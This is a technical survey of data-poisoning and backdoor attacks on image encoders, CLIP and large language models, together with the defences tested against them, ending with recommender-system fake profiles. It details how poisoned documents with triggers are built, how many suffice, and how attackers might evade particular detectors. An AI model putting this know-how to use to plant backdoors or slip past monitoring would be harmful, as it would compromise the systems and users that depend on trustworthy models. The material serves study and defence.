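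| Attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | 50.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| CTRL | 1.1% | 4.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CorruptEncoder | 55.1% | 20.4% | 26.1% | 42.1% |
| BLTO | 45.1% | 77.6% | 31.6% | 51.0% |
| Noisy Alignment | 84.8% | 71.4% | 97.1% | 64.8% |
| BadEncoder (alters the encoder) | 97.1% | 98.4% | 94.2% | 95.1% |

Chen and colleagues report an improvement of 1.2 to 45.9 points. The lower figure excludes BLTO's raw result on BYOL, which is higher than theirs. They discount BLTO because its triggers resemble the target class so closely that they often fool a clean encoder too. This is fair when measuring how much of a backdoor the poisoning created, but an attacker who only wants a wrong answer would not care whether the poisoning caused it.

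The method also extends to captions. A CLIP model trained on 50,000 pairs, 250 of them poisoned, gave the target label to every triggered image. The paper gives the poisoned share as 0.05%, but 250 of 50,000 is 0.5%. This is 50 times the share that Carlini and Terzis used for their 50% result.

### Triggers that people cannot see

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, examined why subtle triggers that work in supervised learning often fail on self-supervised encoders. Contrastive training teaches an encoder to ignore alterations such as colour changes. An encoder that ignores an alteration perfectly gives the original and altered images the same vector, so that alteration cannot serve as a trigger. Many subtle triggers resemble these alterations closely enough that the encoder ignores them too.

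They put several such triggers into BadEncoder's procedure and averaged the results over six dataset combinations. Slight warping succeeded on 11% of images, two photo filters on 21% and 26%, and CTRL's pattern on 29%. Their own attack, published in 2025, trains a second network to design the trigger. The objective rewards colour changes that differ from the usual training alterations and penalises visible differences from the original image. The attack succeeded on 99.1% of images, and accuracy on clean images stayed at about 73%.

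BadEncoder's visible square was already almost as successful, so Zhang and colleagues' main advance is hiding the trigger. They also compare their result of nearly 100% on CIFAR-10 with CTRL's 62 to 85%, but acknowledge that the two attackers have different powers. Their attacker alters the encoder and knows how its developers trained it, while CTRL's attacker only supplies images.

### Why the success rates differ so much

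Three teams tested Saha and colleagues' attack on ImageNet-100 with BYOL. Its success rate was 7.6% in Li and colleagues' test, about 29% in the original and 70.2% in Chen and colleagues'. Li and colleagues used twice the share of poisoned images but shrank all images to 64 by 64 pixels. Saha and colleagues' own figure rose to about 38% when they trained the classifier on 10% of the labels instead of 1%. CTRL beat the patch attack in every setting that Li and colleagues tested, but lost to it in every setting that Chen and colleagues tested with blurring. The success rate therefore depends on the training set-up as well as the attack.

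The success of an attack also depends heavily on the target class. With BYOL, Saha and colleagues' attack caused 74% of the other images to be classified as "gas mask" but only 6% as "vacuum cleaner". Liu and colleagues succeeded in every trial for most target classes but in only one of nine for "dog". The classifier recognised only half of all real dogs, so an image that resembled a dog often wasn't labelled as one. An average over a few classes can hide such failures, and an attacker who can choose the target can do better than the average.

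It is even harder to extrapolate to commercial models. *CleanCLIP* (2023), a study of attacks and defences, used three million image-text pairs to suit its storage and computing resources, whereas CLIP was trained on 400 million. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports that attacks succeed more often on one million pairs than on three million, which suggests that small experiments may exaggerate the danger.

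Carlini and Terzis found that with 300 poisoned pairs, their backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 pairs or three million, but with 75, it weakened once the dataset reached two million. The number of poisoned pairs may therefore matter more than their share of the dataset, up to some dataset size that increases with the number of poisoned pairs. Larger models were easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a model with one million parameters, had mixed results at five million and succeeded consistently at 30 million.

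## Tests of defences for self-supervised encoders

A defender can clean the data before training, change the training itself, inspect or repair the finished encoder, or screen images when the encoder is in use. The earlier defences need access that most users lack. A company that downloads an encoder usually has neither its training data nor any control over its training, and one that uses an encoder through a paid service cannot read its weights either. No certified guarantee exists against poisoned pre-training, so the evidence for all these defences comes from tests against particular attacks.

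### Why supervised defences transfer badly

Many defences for supervised models rely on labels. Neural Cleanse, for example, looks for a small pattern that moves images from every class into one class. It can't be applied directly to an encoder, which outputs vectors and has no classes. A defender can cluster the vectors and treat each cluster as a class. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) object in *The Platonic Defense* that this works only for a fixed set of classes, whereas developers use one encoder for many tasks.

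*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2024), by the team that designed the CTRL attack, identifies a deeper obstacle, which is that contrastive training entangles the backdoor with the model's normal task. The paper uses one framework to compare how supervised and contrastive attacks develop during training and where triggered images end up among the model's features. A supervised model learns the normal task and the backdoor largely independently. In contrastive training, matching two copies of an image serves both tasks, so the encoder learns them together using shared features.

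Supervised defences often depend on separating the backdoor task from the main task. Some look for training examples that the model learns suspiciously fast, some split a class's features into a genuine and a poisoned group, and some remove the parts of the network that serve only the backdoor. Entanglement between the two tasks weakens all these signals, and the team found that existing supervised defences were often inadequate against contrastive attacks.

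### Cleaning the data and changing the training

Finding poisoned images in a training set requires access to the data and usually either an assumption about the trigger or some clean examples. PatchSearch assumes that the trigger is a visible patch. ASSET compares the encoder's behaviour on the training set with its behaviour on clean data from the same source. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on data with 1% poisoned images and let each remove at most 10% of the data. Only the paper's own method and DBCL, a detector designed for CLIP, worked, and only against poisoned captions. PatchSearch found 23% of the images that carried Saha and colleagues' patch. Training an extra classifier with 10,000 clean images raised this to 98%.

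The entanglement study also tested a defence that looks for poisoned images without labels, using their tendency to have unusually similar vectors. The defence removes tightly packed groups of images and retrains the encoder. A stronger version also prunes parts of the network that react too sharply to small changes in their input.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues, in *DIFT*, use the same clue while training is still under way. After each pass over the data, their method works as follows:

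1. It gives each image a density of $1/d_k$, where $d_k$ is the distance from the image's vector to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and selects the densest images.
2. It measures each selected image's average distance to ten trusted images from every class and keeps the images that are far from all classes. A normal image in a dense area should lie close to the trusted images of some class.
3. It keeps only the images that it selects again in later passes, until the set stops changing, and then adds other images with similar vectors.

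The method then trains the encoder briefly on the $n$ suspected images, with vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \sqrt{\|x_i - x_j\|^2 + \epsilon} \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_i \|x_i\|^2 .$$

The first term pushes the vectors apart, which breaks up the cluster, and the second stops them from growing without limit. The constant $\epsilon$ keeps the calculation stable, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. Normal training then resumes without the suspected images.

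Zhu and colleagues poisoned 1% of the images with CTRL. The table averages the attack success rates for three training methods, SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL:

| Dataset | No defence | Filter and retrain | Filter, retrain and prune | DIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 50.6% | 18.5% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.0% | 67.8% | 32.8% | 0.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | 56.7% | 42.5% | 23.1% | 4.7% |

DIFT lowered accuracy on clean images by about one point on the two CIFAR datasets and four points on ImageNet-100. Without the step that pushes vectors apart, the attack still succeeded 86.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR. Removing the poisoned images partway through training therefore does not undo what the encoder has already learned from them.

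DIFT assumes that poisoned images lie far from every normal class, which fits poorly with the finding that contrastive backdoors share features with the target class. Zhu and colleagues saw a clear gap on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, but under an attack that succeeded 99% of the time. Their theoretical argument suggests that poisoned images cluster more loosely when the backdoor is weaker or the poisoned share is smaller, and they tested only a 1% share. An attacker who knew about DIFT might use several triggers to avoid forming one dense cluster. CTRL, which dates from 2023, was not designed to evade DIFT. Choosing the trusted images also requires a list of classes, which a large collection from the web does not have.

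### Inspecting and repairing a finished encoder

DECREE, which Feng, Tao and colleagues introduced in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023), was the first method to check an encoder for backdoors without labels or a classifier. It looks for a small patch that makes the encoder give different pictures nearly the same vector. With a mask $m$ that sets where the patch goes and a pattern $p$ that fills it, the search minimises

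$$-\,\text{average}_{i \ne j}\; s\big(f(x_i'),\, f(x_j')\big) + \lambda \|m\|, \qquad x_i' = (1-m)\odot x_i + m \odot p .$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, $s$ is cosine similarity and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term rewards similar vectors, and the second penalises large patches. A clean encoder should give similar vectors only if the patch hides much of each image. If a very small patch is enough, DECREE reports a backdoor. The search needs the encoder's weights and some unlabelled images. Feng and colleagues tested more than 400 backdoored encoders and reported consistently high accuracy, even with little or no access to the pre-training data.

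Later attacks showed that DECREE depends on small patches and tight clusters. Chen and colleagues re-tested it as a detector of triggered images, measuring the area under the precision-recall curve, where guessing gives about 0.5 in their test. DECREE scored 0.95 against poisoned captions and 0.60 against CTRL's full-image pattern. It scored 0.47 against DRUPE, which alters the encoder so that triggered vectors are spread out like clean ones, and 0.48 against BadEncoder, which does not disguise its vectors in this way. These scores do not directly contradict the results of Feng and colleagues, who judged whole encoders rather than single images.

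A defender who suspects a backdoor can also try to remove it. CleanCLIP does this by fine-tuning the suspect CLIP model on clean image-text pairs. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, tested CleanCLIP on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. It cut the success rate of a simple patch trigger from 93% to 9%, but BadCLIP, an attack that optimises its trigger for CLIP, still succeeded 61% of the time.

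### Comparing an encoder with independent ones

Encoders trained separately on large datasets tend to place the same images close together, even when their architectures differ. Chen, Dong and colleagues use this tendency in their Platonic Representation Defense. If a suspect encoder places a picture among trucks while two trusted encoders place it among pandas, the picture may contain a trigger.

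The encoders' vectors have different lengths and meanings, so the method first trains a network to compare them. For each clean image, the network receives the suspect encoder's vector and those of $K$ reference encoders and turns them into comparable vectors $h^s$ and $h^1, \dots, h^K$. It then computes an energy $E$, which is high when the encoders disagree:

$$-E = \alpha\, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos(h^s, h^k) + \beta ,$$

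where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers. Training lowers the energy when all the vectors come from the same image and raises it when some come from different images. The defender needs a set of clean images but no labels, no triggered examples and no access to the suspect encoder's weights.

A second network repairs suspicious vectors. It learns to remove random noise from the suspect encoder's vectors, using the references as a guide. Given the vector for a panda image with the trigger, it should return roughly the vector that the suspect encoder would have produced for a clean panda image, so a developer can keep the classifier already trained on that encoder.

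With the best possible energy function, the average energy gap between matched and mismatched vectors is at least the mutual information between the suspect encoder and the references, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. If the gap is $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ limits how widely the scores vary, a threshold halfway between the two averages misses at most a fraction $\exp(-\gamma^2/8\kappa^2)$ of mismatches. When $\gamma = 6\kappa$, this bound is 1.1%. The theorem covers only mismatched vectors that come from two unrelated, randomly chosen images, not vectors that an attacker has designed to look compatible.

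Chen and colleagues tested the repair method on ImageNet against seven backdoors in an image encoder, using DINOv2 and SigLIP2 as references. The average attack success rate fell from 99.2% to 3.4%, and accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.6% to 66.5%. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly, to 77.5%, perhaps because the references added useful information. Noisy Alignment still succeeded 18% of the time, while the other six attacks averaged about 1%. The success rate of two backdoors in CLIP fell to zero.

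Another test used an attacker who knows the defence and can corrupt the references. With four clean references, accuracy was 62.5% and the attack never succeeded. Corrupting any single reference other than SigLIP2 had little effect, but corrupting SigLIP2 alone let the attack succeed 25.7% of the time and cut accuracy on clean images to 33%. Corrupting both SigLIP2 and DINOv2 raised the success rate to 70%, and corrupting all four references raised it to 100%.

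Few attackers could tamper with DINOv2 itself, but anyone can download it and look for a trigger that misleads both it and the suspect encoder. The seven backdoors tested included BLTO, whose triggers often fool clean encoders. The defence stopped nearly all of BLTO's attempts, but those triggers were not optimised against the reference encoders. A developer who already trusts two strong encoders could often use one of them instead of the suspect one, so repair makes most sense for a product that would be expensive to rebuild.

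### Screening images at use

Three other defences from 2026 examine each image as it arrives. DEFUSE adapts a pre-trained image generator, SDXL, to recreate the image from the encoder's vector, then uses DINOv2 to compare the result with the original. If a backdoored encoder encodes a panda as a banana, the generator produces a banana and the comparison exposes the mismatch. DEFUSE has to compare what the images depict because the vector does not preserve enough detail to recover the exact pixels.

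*BackdoorIDS*, by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), needs only the encoder and the image. It divides the image into 256 squares and hides them one by one in random order until three quarters are hidden. The encoder's vector for a clean image changes gradually, while the vector for a triggered image barely changes until the hidden squares disable the trigger, then jumps. To detect this jump, the method clusters the vectors and flags the image if they form more than one group.

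Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's CLIPGuard tries to remove the trigger from the image. It covers one part of the image at a time and measures how far CLIP's image vector moves. A segmentation model then outlines regions in the most sensitive parts, and an image-editing program repaints those that look suspicious. The method needs CLIP's image and text vectors as well as these two programs.

The table compares the three with the Platonic defence. The tests used different attacks, encoders and datasets, so small differences mean little.

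| Defence | Needs besides the encoder's outputs | Triggered images | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFUSE | Clean images, image generator, trusted encoder | Misses 2 to 25% | Flags roughly 8 to 23% |
| BackdoorIDS | Nothing | Misses 3 to 17% | Flags 17 to 28% |
| CLIPGuard | Segmentation and repainting programs | Attack succeeds on 1 to 6% | Accuracy falls by 0 to 7 points |
| Platonic defence | Clean images, trusted encoders | Attack succeeds on 3.4% on average | Accuracy rises slightly |

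The false-alarm rates for DEFUSE can be calculated from its reported precision if half the test images carried a trigger. The near-chance scores of the weaker detectors suggest that half of them did.

False alarms are the main obstacle to using the two detectors. Suppose a service receives 1,000 images and one contains a trigger. On a CLIP model with the BadCLIP backdoor, BackdoorIDS would almost certainly catch that image but would also flag about 257 clean ones. When Huang and colleagues counted each wrongly flagged image as an error, the model's accuracy fell from 61% to 47%. BackdoorIDS also stopped working on this model when they heavily compressed the images as JPEGs.

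CLIPGuard repaints the region that most affects an image's vector instead of rejecting the image, but in a clean photograph that region may be the main subject, and repainting it could change the answer. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report that attacks succeeded less often against CLIPGuard than against CleanCLIP in every comparison, although CleanCLIP kept higher accuracy on clean images in three of them. Their results for the ImageNet subset call for caution because accuracy before any defence was only 56 to 62%, which is surprisingly low for ten easily distinguished classes, and two tables give different clean accuracies (52.4% and 58.4%) for what appears to be the same test. They also poisoned 10% of the training images in their main experiments, far more than an attacker could expect to plant in a web-scale dataset.

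Of these three defences, only DEFUSE has results against an attacker who targets the method directly. Chen and colleagues let the attacker read the whole system and add faint noise to the image to make the recreated version look more like the original. The probability that a triggered image would look more suspicious than a clean one fell to 0.78 (guessing gives 0.5). Adding random noise to the images before the check raised it to 0.90. They did not report an attack designed to survive this noise, and the published comparison shows only 50 images. They also put up to 30,000 poisoned images, about 3.3% of the total, into the data used to adapt the generator, and this had no significant effect on detection.

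The BackdoorIDS and CLIPGuard comparisons use only attacks that existed before those defences. An attacker who knew how the defences worked could try to evade BackdoorIDS by training a trigger that fades gradually as more squares disappear, or CLIPGuard by spreading a trigger thinly so that no single region stands out. CLIPGuard did hold an existing trigger that covers the whole image to about 6% success, but that trigger was not designed to evade it.

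### Re-testing the attacks under common conditions

Stopping an attack that would have failed anyway proves little about a defence, so it is useful to check the attacks themselves. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*. They ran six image-only poisoning attacks on the same network with four training methods (SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam), poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10 with "truck" as the target class. They then repeated the four attacks they considered suitable, this time on ImageNet-100.

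| Attack | Success on CIFAR-10 | Success on ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues' patch | 13 to 39% | Near chance |
| PoisonedEncoder | Near chance | Not tested |
| CorruptEncoder | Near chance | Not tested |
| CTRL | Near chance to 98% | Near chance |
| BLTO | 91 to 93% | About 10 points lower |
| Noisy Alignment | 88 to nearly 100% | About 85 to nearly 100% |

Dai and colleagues attribute the failures of PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder to the many clean truck images in the training data, which interfered with the false association. The test is also a poor fit for PoisonedEncoder, because that attack targets one chosen image and has no trigger.

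Zhu and colleagues measured success rates of 49 to 67% for the CTRL attack on ImageNet-100 before applying their defence, DIFT, while Dai and colleagues found that CTRL had almost no effect. Zhu and colleagues had shrunk the images to 64 by 64 pixels, and Dai and colleagues used 224 by 224. DIFT's ImageNet-100 results therefore concern an attack that may hardly work on larger images. DIFT's main tests also did not include Noisy Alignment, the strongest attack in the re-test and the one that the Platonic defence stopped least well.

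Dai and colleagues then tried using the attacks as watermarks. The owner of a dataset adds some triggered images before publishing it. If the owner later suspects that a model was trained on the data, the owner sends the model varied images with and without the trigger. If the trigger makes the outputs noticeably more alike, the model probably learned from the watermarked data.

This test can work even when the backdoor rarely changes a label. With MoCo v2 on CIFAR-10, Saha and colleagues' patch had a success rate of 13%, but it raised the average similarity between vectors by 0.054, compared with at most 0.024 for models trained on other data. Even a failed attack can therefore leave the kind of cluster that density-based defences try to detect. But on ImageNet-100, neither this patch nor CTRL left a usable trace.

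Strong triggers can also produce misleading evidence. A BLTO trigger designed for ImageNet-100 raised the similarity by 0.22 in a SimCLR model trained on the watermarked data, but also by 0.12 in one trained only on CIFAR-10. An owner who set the threshold too low could accuse a developer who had never used the dataset. The owner knows which trigger to test, but someone checking a downloaded encoder for an attacker's backdoor has to find the trigger first.

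## Scaling experiments on poisoned language-model pre-training

Language models train on billions or trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), and larger models usually train on more. Poisoning therefore becomes harder as models grow if an attacker must control a fixed share of the text, but not if a fixed number of documents is enough. In the second case, a larger collection also offers more places to plant those documents. Carlini and Terzis's experiments on image-text models had already suggested that the number of poisoned examples might matter more than their share of the data.

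### Experiments with a fixed share

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch and poisoned 0.1% of the training tokens. Three of their four attacks used a trigger meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat the private text in its prompt or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and biased the model towards a particular product or false claim whenever a user asked for a comparison.

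The models were then turned into chatbots using clean data, first by supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and then by direct preference optimisation, which trained them to favour the better of two answers. Every attack except the one on harmful requests still had a measurable effect afterwards. The trigger for gibberish output worked on up to 100% of prompts, and without it the poisoned models wrote as fluently as clean ones. This backdoor survived both stages even when only 0.001% of the training tokens were poisoned.

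All the models trained on 100 billion tokens, so poisoning 0.001% of the data always meant one million tokens. The experiment could not show whether the share or the absolute number of poisoned tokens mattered.

### A fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data by increasing the data while keeping the number the same. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then a long run of random tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents at random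 through the training data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of data. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

They measured gibberish by its perplexity. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$ this is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right).$$

Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised average perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text became noticeably worse. For scale, perplexity would be 100 if every token had a probability of 1%.

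With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up 420,000 tokens. The last column of the table shows how many documents the attacker would have needed if success had depended on the share in the smallest model:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.0035% share |
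|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

The poisoned share fell by a factor of 22, yet the attack still worked.

The number of poisoned documents needed varied somewhat between models. In the 250-document training curves published by Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study, the 2-billion-parameter model began to produce gibberish about 45% of the way through training, the two larger models at 55 to 60%, and the smallest at about 75%. By then the models had seen roughly 110 to 190 poisoned documents, which is consistent with the finding that 100 were too few. By the end of training, perplexity had risen by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the others.

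The earlier results fit this range. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack clearly worked with one million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 168,000 and worked with 420,000. The comparison is rough because the two teams wrote their poisoned documents differently.

### What the number depends on

Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could hide any dilution by the extra clean data. The runs with half and twice the data test for this by changing the amount of data but not the model. The 600-million-parameter model began to produce gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. The 2-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. But these runs cover only a fourfold range of data, so there could still be some dilution over the full 22-fold range.

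Souly and colleagues also tested a trigger that made Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German. They resumed training from saved versions of the model and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned passages. In another test, they resumed training from points about a quarter, half and almost all of the way through the original run. Four fully poisoned batches were enough to implant the trigger each time, however much clean text the model had already seen.

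Those four batches contained 4,096 passages, far more than 250. Souly and colleagues found that poisoning is less efficient when the poisoned passages are packed densely into batches. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. Each batch produces only one step, however many poisoned passages it contains.

They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests and added poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. For a dataset of $n$ examples, $\beta$ of them poisoned, they fitted the attack success rate as

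$$\text{success rate} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}} .$$

By this formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in one of 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same results. The training step size mattered much more than the amount of data. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as they reduced the step size by a factor of 16.

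The figure of 250 poisoned documents is specific to the gibberish attack and this training set-up. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a narrow set of simple behaviours, which Anthropic describes as low-stakes. Earlier researchers had found it harder to make a model write insecure code or bypass its safety training. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest in use, and Anthropic considers it unclear whether the pattern continues in larger models. The researchers inserted the poisoned documents directly into the training data, so the experiments do not measure how often planted text reaches real training data.

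A backdoor may not need its trigger to appear in the training text. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) poisoned less than 0.005% of the tokens to teach models a secret response to a secret prompt, neither of which appeared in the training data.

### How backdoors survive further training

After planting the language-switching backdoor in Pythia, Souly and colleagues trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. In a shorter test near the end of Pythia's original training run, success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so steps 10 to 100 would lower it about as much as steps 100 to 1,000. Phrases similar to the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor at first, but clean training soon stopped this, which makes accidental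 discovery less likely.

Fine-tuning against the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues simulated safety training by fine-tuning poisoned models on German questions with English answers. A hundred examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. Fine-tuning on unrelated harmless data could also remove a backdoor but took more examples. In Llama, a backdoor planted at the start of fine-tuning had almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples.

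The simulated safety training used examples that directly opposed the behaviour the attacker had planted, and a real developer may lack such examples. Ordinary chatbot training, for example, contains little that would correct a model for producing gibberish after a rare phrase. Ordinary safety training does teach models to refuse harmful requests, which may be why Zhang and colleagues' backdoor for such requests did not survive it. Their models may also have been too weak to learn that attack properly, since the trigger often made their answers incoherent.

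Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 gibberish models through any later training, so they have not shown that a backdoor from 250 documents would survive in a finished chatbot. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who used one million poisoned tokens, about 2.4 times as many as the 250 documents contain.

Studies differ on how model size affects the persistence of poisoning. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After supervised fine-tuning on clean data, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that backdoors planted in pre-training can survive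 when models are later trained on clean data to become agents that run commands, and that these backdoors work more often in larger models. The two teams planted different behaviours and used different later training, so neither trend may hold for models in general.

### A theory of damage to clean performance

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, examined how poison affects a model's ordinary performance. They compared the perplexity of poisoned and clean models on clean text:

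$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the training tokens. They trained models similar to OLMo, an open research model, in five sizes from 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters. The poison was either gibberish or French text after a trigger. The damage approximately followed a power law, $\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a$, in which $C$ and $a$ changed with model size and over the course of training.

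The exponent $a$ was not a whole number, but a simple argument predicts $a = 2$. A small amount of poison moves the best parameters by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the loss near its minimum rises with the square of that distance, so the loss should rise in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. Halder and colleagues proved this result for smooth losses with a well-defined minimum, so any other exponent needs a different explanation.

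They found one in a form of linear regression that they could solve exactly. Its clean data contain rare but very large values, and the chance of a value above $t$ is $t^{-q}$. Training limits the influence of each example to a cap $\tau$. A higher cap preserves more information from the rare values but gives poisoned examples more influence. The damage at the best cap depends on how much data there is compared with the number of parameters. Leaving out constants, the results are:

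| Data per parameter | Damage for a given cap | Damage at the best cap | With $q = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | $\tau^{-q} + \varepsilon\tau^2$ | $\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$ | $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ |
| Ample | $\left(\tau^{-(q-1)} + \varepsilon\tau\right)^2$ | $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$ | $\varepsilon$ |

When $q = 2$, cutting the poison to a hundredth of its original amount reduces the damage tenfold with limited data and a hundredfold with ample data. A single poisoned example can spoil a parameter when data is limited, because that parameter may have only a few clean examples. With ample data, poison reaches every parameter, but many clean examples dilute it.

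Simulations of the regression matched both exponents, but Halder and colleagues leave the connection to language models as an open question. They argue that stopping training after a finite time acts like the cap. This argument relies on assumptions about the curvature of the loss, which they measured in one model with 168 million parameters.

The theory does not settle whether planting a backdoor requires poisoning a certain share of the data or a certain number of documents, because $\Delta$ measures damage on clean text, not whether the trigger works. A model can have a working backdoor with almost no such damage, as Souly and colleagues' models did. Halder and colleagues also used larger poisoned shares than the backdoor studies.

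The two results are compatible. Halder and colleagues warn that the power law may not hold at shares as tiny as those of Souly and colleagues. If it did, going from 0.0035% to 0.00016% would reduce the clean damage about 22-fold for $a = 1$ and about 470-fold for $a = 2$. The backdoor could still work equally well, because clean text almost never contains the trigger and so barely dilutes what the model has learned about it.

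### Filtering and detection

If a fixed number of documents is enough to poison a model, a filter's value depends on how many the attacker plants. Removing 60% of 250 documents would leave 100, too few for the gibberish attack. If the attacker planted 10,000, the filter would have to remove 99% to leave 100. Hu and colleagues similarly conclude that filters would need to catch nearly all the poison.

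Graf and colleagues inserted poisoned comments into copies of real web pages and ran the copies through the filters used for a recent version of OLMo. Only 5.5% of the poisoned pages passed, but only 7.2% passed with their original comments, so the filters were mostly rejecting pages for reasons unrelated to the poison. At a 5.5% pass rate, 550 of 10,000 poisoned documents would remain.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the poison designed to make a model produce gibberish or repeat its instructions, but about two thirds of the false or biased claims survived. Rewriting therefore helps most against the kind of attack that Souly and colleagues studied. Both filters and rewriting programs find less to remove when the poison is a claim in ordinary prose.

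A developer can also search a finished model for backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner, which tries to make a model reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised. The scanner then looks for recurring strings and checks whether they change the model's behaviour in suspicious ways. Its developers tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It requires no prior knowledge of the trigger, but it offers no guarantee and may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

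*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's premise on such a trigger. The model had a backdoor that responded to users who seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts it generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. A fixed phrase like the one in Souly and colleagues' experiments may be easier to recover, because the same string appears in every poisoned document.

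## Laboratory attacks on recommender systems and the defences tested against them

A fake profile contains a rating for the item the attacker wants to promote and other ratings, called fillers, that link the account to genuine users and make it look ordinary. Researchers have published methods for choosing fillers since at least 2004. *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) notes that attackers still use methods that old.

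### Random, average and bandwagon profiles

A *random* profile rates items picked at random from the catalogue. An *average* profile gives each filler item its average rating from genuine users, which the attacker has to know or estimate. A *bandwagon* profile includes some very popular items, because many genuine users have rated them too.

In the following example, a service predicts Ana's rating for film T, which the attacker is promoting. The similarity between Ana and another user is the correlation between their ratings of films A to D.

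| User | A | B | C | D | T | Similarity to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | ? | |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Chloe | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Dev | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | −1.00 |
| Fake, random | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | −0.32 |
| Fake, average | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.95 |

Suppose the service takes a weighted average of the ratings from users whose similarity to Ana is positive. Without an attack, it uses Ben's and Chloe's ratings and predicts 1.5 stars. The random profile does not change the prediction, because its similarity to Ana is negative. The average profile raises the prediction to 2.7, and five copies raise it to 4.0.

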